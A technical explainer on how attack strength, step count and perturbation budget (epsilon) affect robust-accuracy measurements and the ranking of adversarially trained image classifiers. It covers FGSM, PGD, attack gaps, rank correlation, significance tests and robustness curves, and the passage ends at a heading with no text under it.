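# How attack strength and perturbation budget change the ranking of robust models

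## What do PGD-2, PGD-8 and FGSM at a given epsilon measure?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. In image classification, the alteration is usually a change in pixel values too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first described such inputs, usually called adversarial examples, for deep neural networks.

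The standard way to measure robustness is to attack the model. An algorithm searches for a small change to each test image that makes the model mislabel it, and robust accuracy is the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This number depends on how much the algorithm may change each image and how well it searches. Labels such as FGSM, PGD-2 and PGD-8 specify only part of this, which makes it hard to compare models across papers.

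### The threat model and epsilon

A threat model states what the attacker knows and may change. In the most common one the attacker knows everything about the network (the "white-box" setting) and may replace a clean image $x$ with any image $z$ that satisfies

$$\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) sets it out in this form. Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image. The l-infinity norm, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any one of those values, and epsilon (ε) is the limit on it. The attacker can change every value at once as long as none changes by more than ε, so the allowed images fill a box centred on $x$. Papers write ε as a fraction of 255 because ordinary image files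 store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At 8/255, a pixel value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108.

The usual values of epsilon are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard around 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes. *Keep It Real* (2025) also describes these two values as the usual ones. Some studies of compressed networks include lower values too. For example, *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) uses five levels from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

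Such limits are meant to keep the correct label the same for $x$ and every allowed $z$. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that AutoAttack (an ensemble of four attacks) produces at that size. If ε is large enough, the question stops making sense. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

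The units of ε also vary. Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, in pixel levels, and ε = 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, in fractions of the pixel range. So 8, 8/255 and 0.031 are all the same budget, while 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times as large.

### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest attack in common use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it:

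$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The loss $L$ grows as the model with weights θ assigns less probability to the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network.

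Under an l-infinity limit, moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the best attack would move every pixel as far as allowed. It would need only the direction for each pixel, not the size of its gradient, even though the sizes show which pixels matter most. Discarding the sizes also seems to make little difference at small budgets. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) found that iterative attacks with and without the sign function did about equally well against a robust network at ε = 4/255.

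A real network's loss is not a straight-line function, so the gradient at $x$ may point the wrong way further out in the box. The obvious remedy is to take a smaller step, compute the gradient again, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

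The step size is α, and the clipping function moves any pixel outside the box to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one pixel level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in pixel levels. The number of steps in this early attack therefore rose with the budget, from 5 at ε = 4 to 10 at ε = 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, has the same update with a different start:

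$$x^{0} = x + \delta_0, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The random offset $\delta_0$ starts the attack at a random point inside the box, whereas BIM starts at the clean image. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves an image to the nearest allowed one. For a box, this means clipping each pixel separately. If the allowed range is 92 to 108 and a step of 2 takes a pixel from 107 to 109, projection puts it back at 108. Because the start is random, a second run can succeed where the first failed, so researchers often use several restarts and count an image as robust only if every run fails. For example, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps, three restarts and a step size of ε/4.

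FGSM is a single PGD step with α equal to ε, as *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) points out, provided that the step starts from the clean image.

The step size limits how much of the budget an attack can use, because $k$ steps cannot move a pixel further than $k\alpha$ from where it started. With α = 2/255, two steps from the clean image cover at most 4/255, which is half of a nominal 8/255 budget. With a random start, a pixel may begin at the opposite edge of the allowed range from the one it needs to reach, and then it has 16/255 to cover. *Domain-Aware Pruning* sets α to half of ε at every level, so two steps from the clean image can reach the edge. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shrinks the step size as the number of steps grows, which keeps the total distance at 1.25ε for budgets up to 16/255. Once an attack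 can reach the edge, extra steps may add little. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, and they call it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of iterations.

### Adversarially trained, pruned and quantized models

Adversarial training is the main defence against these attacks. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

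$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

that is, find the weights whose average loss is smallest when every image has suffered its worst allowed change δ. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so a short PGD run stands in for it. Some developers mix in clean images: *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) averages the loss on clean and on attacked images. The training attack has its own ε, step size and step count, and these need not match the ones in the test. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps and tested it with up to 20.

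Pruning and quantization instead aim to make networks smaller and more efficient to run. O’Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) list faster inference and lower power consumption among the reasons for using them. Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) writes the pruned network as $f(x;\, m \odot \theta)$, where the mask $m$ is 1 for each weight kept and 0 for each weight removed, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. At 80% sparsity, four in five weights are zero. Developers usually retrain the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy.

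Quantization stores numbers at lower precision. In the 8-bit scheme of *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026), a number $w$ becomes a whole number from 0 to 255:

$$Q_8(w) = \operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{round}(w/s) + z,\; 0,\; 255\big), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,\big(Q_8(w) - z\big).$$

The scale $s$ is the spacing between neighbouring levels, the zero-point $z$ is the level that stands for zero, and $\hat{w}$ is the value the network actually works with. Take $s$ = 0.02 and $z$ = 128. A weight of 0.305 is 15.25 spacings above zero, rounds to 15, goes into memory as 143, and comes back as 0.30. (The 255 here has nothing to do with the 255 in ε. Both come from 8-bit storage.)

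### Two readings of "PGD-2" and "PGD-8"

The number after "PGD" usually counts steps. *Noise as a Resource for Learning in Knowledge Distillation* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2019) defines PGD-N as an attack of N steps. The label omits the paper's other settings, which were an ε of 0.031, a step size of 0.03 and five random starts, with the worst result reported. Some labels also include the number of restarts. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), PGD-50-10 means 50 steps and 10 restarts. The number can also describe the training attack. PGD2-AT in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) is evidently adversarial training with two steps, while the test columns beside it range from PGD-10 to PGD-50.

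On the other reading, the number is ε in units of 1/255, because papers often drop the denominator. *HYDRA* (2020), a paper on pruning robust networks, reports results for a weaker adversary at 2/255 and a stronger one at 8/255, and labels them ε = 2 and ε = 8. Shortened to PGD-2 and PGD-8, these labels would look like step counts. *BreakingBED* (2021), a study of compressed networks, gives its attack in full as ε = 2, α = 0.5 and 1,000 iterations, which could be shortened to PGD-2 by budget or PGD-1000 by steps.

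Confusing the number of steps with ε can lead readers to misinterpret a change in ranking. Going from 2 steps to 8 at a fixed ε searches the same set of allowed images more thoroughly, so if two models change order, at least one of the measurements was misleading. Going from 2/255 to 8/255 enlarges the set, and a model may really be better at 2/255 and worse at 8/255, with no error in either measurement.

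The quickest way to tell whether the number in a label like "PGD-8" is a step count or a budget is to see which of the two the paper fixes elsewhere. If the text fixes ε at 8/255 and the columns read PGD-10 and PGD-20, the columns give step counts. If it fixes the step count and the columns read 1, 2, 4 and 8, they give budgets. The values also help, since common step counts are 7, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 100. Eight is an unusual step count but the standard budget on CIFAR-10, so a bare "PGD-8" is worth checking.

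The size of the drop in accuracy also helps show whether the numbers refer to steps or epsilon. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 87.3% with no attack, 50.0% under a 7-step attack at ε = 8/255, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at the same epsilon. If accuracy halves between "PGD-2" and "PGD-8", the numbers probably refer to epsilon, although a two-step attack with a very small step size could produce the same pattern.

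Papers label these settings inconsistently and sometimes wrongly. *Deadwooding* (2022), a pruning paper, lists PGD "step sizes" of 10, 50 and 100, which must be numbers of steps. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018), ε is the size of one PGD step, 0.025, and ρ is the limit on the total change, 0.1. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* uses Δ for the limit and $n$ for the number of steps. *Domain-Aware Pruning* grades its attacks by ε but also increases the number of steps, from 5 for ε up to 1/255 to 10 for ε of 2/255 and above.

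Two compression papers and one on adversarial training easily avoid these problems. *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (2020) plots the accuracy of pruned networks against the number of iterations in one graph and against ε in another. *BreakingBED* states all three settings. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) puts both numbers in the label PGD$_\delta$-20, where δ is the attack's epsilon and 20 is evidently the step count.

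From here on, the number after PGD is the number of steps, and epsilon is given separately. "PGD-8 at ε = 2/255" means eight steps with the perturbation limited to 2/255, in the l-infinity norm unless another is named.

### Why any attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a test set has $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The true robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the share of images for which no allowed change causes an error:

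$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(z) = y_i \ \text{for every allowed } z\big],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. An attack $A$ does not check every allowed $z$. It produces one candidate $A(x_i)$ per image, and the measured figure is

$$R_A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

If the classifier is right on every allowed image, it is right on the attack's candidate, so any image that counts toward $R$ also counts toward $R_A$. An image can count toward $R_A$ but not $R$ if the attack misses an adversarial example. $R_A$ is therefore never below $R$. The difference between them, called the attack gap, is usually unknown because, as Croce and colleagues note, computing $R$ exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. Certified methods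 give a lower bound on $R$ by proving that some images are safe, but Croce and colleagues say this bound is often far too low.

Mądry and colleagues tested one MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and got tighter upper bounds on its robust accuracy with stronger attacks. Accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD-40. With 100 PGD steps it was 91.8%, with 40 steps and 20 restarts 90.4%, and with 100 steps and 20 restarts 89.3%. All five figures are valid upper bounds, and the lowest is the most informative, though it isn't guaranteed to be close to the true value.

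Accuracy under FGSM can be far higher than true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, tested only with FGSM. At that budget the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and a classifier can give that square only one label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy could therefore be at most 10%.

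### A linear model worked by hand

For a linear classifier with two classes, a simple formula gives the worst allowed change exactly. For example, a classifier for three-pixel images might have the weights $w$ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). It computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the image and $b$ is a constant, and chooses the positive class if the result is above zero. For an image that belongs to the positive class, we call this result the margin.

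To do the most damage, lower the first pixel by ε, raise the second by ε and lower the third by ε. These changes reduce the margin by 0.5ε, 0.3ε and 0.2ε. The total is

$$\varepsilon\,(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = \varepsilon \,\|w\|_1 = 1.0\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an image with a margin of 0.05 still has 0.019 left and survives. An image with a margin of 0.02 ends up at −0.011, and the classifier gets it wrong. That second image would have been safe at 5/255, since its margin runs out at 5.1/255.

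The effect grows with the number of pixels, so the three-pixel example understates it. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with $n$ weights of average size $m$, the attack reduces the margin by ε$mn$. For 3,072 weights of average size 0.01, a budget of 8/255 reduces it by about 0.96. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

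FGSM finds this worst case in one step, because the gradient has the same sign everywhere in the box. For the same reason every PGD step pushes in the same direction, and projection halts the attack at the corner that FGSM has already reached. Once PGD has converged, the two agree exactly. (A pixel that is already fully white cannot get any brighter, so the real damage may be less than ε$\|w\|_1$, but this limits both attacks equally.)

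Even here, PGD can stop before it converges. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at the wrong edge of the box needs eight steps to cross it. Two steps from the clean image move each pixel by 4/255 and reduce the margin by only 0.016. The image with margin 0.02 then withstands the two-step attack, although FGSM breaks it. So a two-step attack can be weaker than a one-step attack, which the label "PGD-2" doesn't indicate.

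If FGSM and a converged PGD attack disagree, a linear approximation of the loss is inaccurate somewhere within the allowed perturbations. This is usually because the network is curved there, and in bad cases its gradients are misleading, which is known as gradient masking. With more than two classes, the attacks can disagree slightly even on a linear model, because the gradient combines the rival classes with weights that change as the image changes. This effect is unlikely to explain the gap in the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, where accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM at 8/255 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

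The straight-line approximation is more accurate at smaller budgets, where Mądry and colleagues observed that FGSM tends to find nearly the same examples as PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports the same pattern for adversarial fine-tuning, where it directly compares FGSM's perturbations with those of PGD-7. The perturbations were very similar at small ε, but as ε grew they became less alike and FGSM became the weaker attack.

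## When can two evaluations rank the same models differently?

An attack that misses some adversarial examples overstates a model's robust accuracy. This can change the ranking only if the attack overstates some models' accuracy by more points than others'. The ranking can also change by chance, or because the two evaluations use different values of epsilon, which may change which model is truly better.

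### True accuracy plus an attack gap

Fix epsilon and an attack $A$. For each model $i$, the measured robust accuracy is the true robust accuracy plus the attack gap:

$$R_{A,i} = R_i + g_{A,i}, \qquad g_{A,i} \ge 0 .$$

Here are three models with invented numbers, in percentage points:

| Invented model | True robust accuracy | Attack gap | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 45 | 12 | 57 |
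| H | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| K | 40 | 3 | 43 |

H is the most robust, but the attack puts F first. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's shows why:

$$R_{A,F} - R_{A,H} = (R_F - R_H) + (g_{A,F} - g_{A,H}) = -5 + 10 = 5 .$$

An attack ranks two models in the wrong order when the less robust model's gap exceeds the other's by more than the true difference between the models. If both gaps were 12, F would score 57 and H would score 62, which are far too high but in the right order. An attack can therefore be bad at measuring robustness and still good at ranking. Even a strong attack with small gaps can misorder two models that are half a point apart.

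Because H's gap cannot be negative, F's true lead is at least its measured lead minus F's own gap. A measured lead is therefore genuine if it is larger than the leader's gap, however poorly the attack worked against the other model. F leads by 5 points but has a gap of 12, so its measured lead doesn't show that it is more robust than H. The first check on a doubtful ranking is therefore a stronger attack on the top model.

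A second attack can show that the gap is at least a certain size. If accuracy falls from 57% under one attack to 48% under another at the same epsilon, the first attack's gap was at least 9 points. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty ways of training robust networks, mostly fast methods that use a one-step attack during training. On CIFAR-10, a fast method called SSAT scored 52.40% under PGD-10, 4 points ahead of standard multi-step adversarial training at 48.35%. Under AutoAttack, SSAT scored 38.33%, 6 points behind standard training at 44.33%. The PGD-10 gap was therefore at least 14 points for SSAT and at least 4 for standard training.

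AutoAttack also gives only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so this doesn't strictly prove that standard training is better. SSAT could be more robust only if AutoAttack overstated standard training's robust accuracy by more than 6 points. A certified lower bound above 38.33% for standard training would prove that it is better.

Switching to a stronger attack often lowers accuracy by a similar amount for most models, but the exceptions can change the ranking. In 2022, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested fifteen CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with two 100-step attacks. One was PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other, which was stronger, switched between three loss functions as it ran. Under the stronger attack, eleven of the models lost between 1.9 and 2.6 more points of accuracy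 and kept their order relative to one another. The other four lost 1.0, 3.7, 4.6 and 7.0 points, and the one that lost 7.0, listed as Zhang2020Geometry, dropped from first place to fifth.

### A different epsilon

Changing epsilon can reverse the true order of two models, and then neither ranking is wrong. For example, one model might have a true robust accuracy of 70% at 2/255 and 40% at 8/255, while another has 65% and 48% (again, invented numbers). Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found such reversals among CIFAR-10 models, whose robustness curves cross, in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*.

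It can be hard to tell a real reversal from a false one because the attack gap also depends on epsilon. If two models change places between 2/255 and 8/255, their true accuracies may have crossed, or the attack may have become much weaker against one of them at the larger budget. Risse and colleagues measured their curves with PGD, so their rankings also depend on PGD's attack gap on each model. A reversal is more likely to be real if it persists when both budgets are tested again with a stronger attack.

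### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ models, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} .$$

The true order of the invented models is H, F, K, and the measured order is F, H, K. The two orders agree on two of the three pairs (F and K, H and K) and disagree on the third (F and H), so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. With three models, tau can take only four values (1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1), so it is a crude measure for a paper that compares three or four models.

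Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, explain tau using the probability $p$ that two rankings agree on a randomly chosen pair, where τ = 2$p$ − 1. A tau of 0.9 therefore means that the rankings agree on 95% of pairs. Yilmaz and colleagues note that researchers who study search engines often treat rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as equivalent.

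For robustness that would be a dangerous rule. Suppose a weak attack ranks $n$ models perfectly except for one broken defence, which belongs in last place but comes first. The broken model is in the wrong order with each of the $n$ − 1 others, and every other pair is right, so

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2(n-1)}{n(n-1)/2} = 1 - \frac{4}{n} .$$

Two rankings of 40 models can have a Kendall's tau of 0.9 even when the top model in one is the worst in the other. If the remaining 39 models keep the same order, the rankings agree on 741 of 780 pairs.

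Two attacks can agree on how to order most pairs of models but disagree about which models are best. Antoniou and colleagues tested fifteen models with two attacks, which ordered 99 of the 105 pairs the same way (Kendall's tau of 0.89). But the model ranked first under the weaker attack ranks no higher than fifth under the stronger one, and tau is only 0.2 among the weaker attack's top five. Yilmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in a comparison of search systems, where tau was 0.898 overall and 0.156 among the ten best.

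They proposed a measure, AP correlation, that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily. It compares each model only with those ranked above it:

$$\tau_{ap} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1 ,$$

where $C(i)$ is the number of models above position $i$ that really do belong above the model at that position. A mistake at position 2 affects a fraction with a denominator of 1, while a mistake at position 15 affects one with a denominator of 14. For the same fifteen models, taking the stronger attack's order as correct, AP correlation is 0.68. The formula assumes that no two models tie, which can fail when a strong attack reduces several undefended networks to 0%. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, developed a weighted tau that allows for ties.

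Tau can also make a disagreement look worse than it is, because a swap between models 0.1 points apart lowers it as much as a swap between models 20 points apart. Vigna ranked the pages of English Wikipedia by the number of links to each page and by PageRank, which also depends on where the links come from. The top pages were nearly the same, but tau was only 0.75, and it fell to 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links. A long list of nearly equal models could similarly produce a low tau without any serious error.

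### Sampling error and paired tests

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of images would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on a subset of 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the interval on the subset runs from roughly 47% to 53%.

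Strong attacks take a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes run them on fewer images. For example, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 model scored 57.2% under a 100-step attack without restarts. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 images and got 52.9%. The restarts probably caused most of the 4.3-point drop, but a subset of that size could easily be a point or two harder or easier than the full test set. Running both attacks on the same 1,000 images would have removed most of the doubt.

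The same reasoning applies when comparing two models under one attack. With separate test sets of 10,000 images each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points at 50% accuracy, so a one-point lead could easily be luck. But the models are normally tested on the same images, and many of those are easy for both or hard for both, so they don't help determine which model is better.

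McNemar's test therefore uses only the images on which the models disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only the second does. If the models are equally robust against that attack, $b$ and $c$ should be about the same. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} ,$$

and it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time when there is no real difference. (When $b$ + $c$ is below about 25, an exact binomial test is the usual choice.)

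Suppose the second model classifies 100 more of 10,000 images correctly than the first, a lead of one point. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. If $b$ = 300 and $c$ = 400, McNemar's statistic is 14.3, which is strong evidence of a difference. If $b$ = 2,450 and $c$ = 2,550, the statistic is only 2.0, and the lead could well be chance. Both cases could have the same accuracies, so a reader needs the result for each image to run the test, not just a table of percentages.

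Real models seem closer to the case with few disagreements. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) compared 16 healthy models on 500 images. The models largely agreed on which images were hard under AutoAttack, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.82 between two models' orderings of the images. With that much agreement, a paired test can detect much smaller differences than the standard errors of the separate accuracies suggest.

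Significance tests and larger test sets do not prevent a false ranking caused by unequal attack gaps. The difference between Models F and H, at 57% and 52% on 10,000 images, would be clearly significant under McNemar's test however their errors overlapped, but the order would still be wrong. Adding images makes the measured difference more precise without making the attack stronger.

### Training seeds

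Training is random too. The initial weights and the order of the training images usually depend on a number called the seed, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different networks. A paired test can show that one network is better than another under a given attack, but researchers need several runs of each training method to show that one method is better.

For standard adversarial training the variation is small. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 averaged 52.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. The paper's own method averaged 54.91% with a standard deviation of 0.13, so seeds are a very unlikely explanation for its lead. (These deviations can be smaller than the 0.5-point sampling error because every run faced the same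 test images.)

Fast training methods can vary much more between runs. Over three runs each, Pan and Yao found standard deviations under AutoAttack of 0.08 points for standard adversarial training, 5.33 for the fast method FGSM-RS and 25.27 for ELLE, another fast method. The reversal between SSAT and standard training is too large for random seeds to explain, since SSAT's standard deviation was 1.55 points under AutoAttack and 0.45 under PGD-10. But some neighbours in the same ranking are effectively tied. Two of the best fast methods, LIET and FGSM-PGI, scored 49.99% and 49.89%, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.08 points, so another three runs could easily swap them.

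Averaging over seeds can also hide very different outcomes. Pan trained one fast method with four seeds. Two runs reached about 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two collapsed to about 7.5%. The mean was 29.1%, which is far from the accuracy of any of the four networks. A safeguard then prevented the collapse in all four runs, but Pan points out that this result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%.

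Seeds can matter even more for certified robustness, the share of images that a verifier can prove safe. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. Ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the certified share at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The networks had ordinary, not adversarial, training, and the verifier had five minutes per image, so some of the spread may reflect how easy each network was to verify. Le and Cao also looked at eleven papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

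## Does the ranking hold when epsilon changes?

The ranking often changes with epsilon. In one 2020 comparison, the most robust of five classifiers at 1/255 was fourth at 8/255, and newer comparisons with stronger attacks have found similar reversals. The causes are easiest to see on a plot of robust accuracy at every epsilon.

### Robustness curves and minimum-norm attacks

Such a plot is called a robustness curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed it so that researchers would not have to pick a single threshold. The curve shows robust error against ε. On a test set, this error is 1 − $R(\varepsilon)$, where $R(\varepsilon)$ is the true robust accuracy defined earlier. At ε = 0 the only allowed image is the original, so the curve starts at the clean error. A larger box contains every smaller one, so robust error cannot fall as ε grows, which means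 robust accuracy cannot rise.

There is another way to write $R(\varepsilon)$. Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the model already gets it wrong. Then

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d_i > \varepsilon\big].$$

Suppose five images have distances of 0, 1.5, 3, 5 and 9, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is 80% at 1/255, 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. The five distances also determine the accuracy at any other budget.

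A minimum-norm attack estimates these distances. PGD looks for the highest loss inside a box of fixed size, whereas a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change δ that causes an error:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y .$$

One run over the test set therefore gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while PGD needs a new run for each ε. The attack may miss the smallest change that fools the model, so the curve is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy at each ε.

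*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), a form of projected gradient descent in which the box changes size as the attack runs. FMN uses a margin $L$, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. $L$ is negative when the model is wrong. Each iteration first adjusts ε and then δ.

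Until the attack has found an adversarial example, it guesses how far away the decision boundary is by treating the model as linear. In the l-infinity norm the guess is

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \|\delta\|_\infty + \frac{L}{\|\nabla L\|_1} .$$

For the earlier three-pixel linear classifier, whose absolute weights sum to 1.0, FMN's first guess for ε on an image with a margin of 0.02 is 0.02, or 5.1/255, which is exactly right. On a real network the guess will be inexact. So once FMN has an adversarial example, it shrinks ε by a small percentage to test whether a smaller change is enough, and it enlarges ε again if the current image is no longer adversarial. After each adjustment it takes one gradient step that lowers $L$ and projects the result onto the new box. The image crosses back and forth over the decision boundary in smaller and smaller steps, and FMN returns the smallest successful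 change it found.

Attacks of this kind can be about as strong as AutoAttack at the standard budgets. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several of them, including FMN, and tested 30 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on 1,000 images each. At l-infinity budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, their largest combination gave robust accuracies within one point of AutoAttack's on all 30 models. All its attacks need gradients, though, so gradient masking could make them all fail.

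### Five classifiers at three budgets

Risse and colleagues used robustness curves to compare five CIFAR-10 classifiers. All had the same small architecture, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, but were trained differently. One had standard training and one had adversarial training. A third, KW, used a loss function based on a provable bound on the worst case. MMR + AT combined adversarial training with a penalty for decision boundaries too close to the training images, and MMR-UNIV used a similar penalty for the l-infinity and l1 norms together. The table gives robust error on the full test set under PGD, so lower is better.

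| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% (1st) | 68% (3rd) | 92% (4th) |
| MMR + AT | 42% (2nd) | 63% (2nd) | 84% (2nd) |
| KW | 43% (3rd) | 57% (1st) | 73% (1st) |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% (4th) | 74% (4th) | 91% (3rd) |
| Standard training | 60% (5th) | 99% (5th) | 100% (5th) |

Five models make ten pairs. Between 1/255 and 4/255, three pairs change order (adversarial training with KW, adversarial training with MMR + AT, and KW with MMR + AT), so Kendall's tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Between 4/255 and 8/255, only adversarial training and MMR-UNIV swap order, and tau is 0.8. Between 1/255 and 8/255, all four of these pairs are reversed, and tau is 0.2. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly used for CIFAR-10.

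Some of these ranking changes may be noise. At 8/255, adversarial training has an error of 92% and MMR-UNIV has 91%, but these figures are rounded to whole points, so the real difference could be anything from almost zero to almost two points. If these two models had not swapped places, the order at 8/255 would be the same as at 4/255, and tau between 1/255 and 8/255 would be 0.4. The one-point difference between KW and MMR + AT at 1/255 is equally doubtful.

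The evidence is much stronger for the reversal between adversarial training and KW, which is very probably real. Adversarial training is 5 points better at 1/255, 11 points worse at 4/255 and 19 points worse at 8/255. Sampling error can't explain differences that large. For KW's lead at 8/255 to be false, PGD would have to overstate KW's robust accuracy, measured at only 27%, by more than 19 points. For adversarial training's lead at 1/255 to be false, PGD would have to overstate its accuracy by more than 5 points, which is unlikely because even one gradient step usually works well at such a small budget.

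In 2020 most papers would have missed a change in ranking across epsilon values. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for a handful, and only five for a wide range. Three of those last five were about randomized smoothing, a certified defence that produces a radius for each image anyway.

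### How badly can two budgets disagree?

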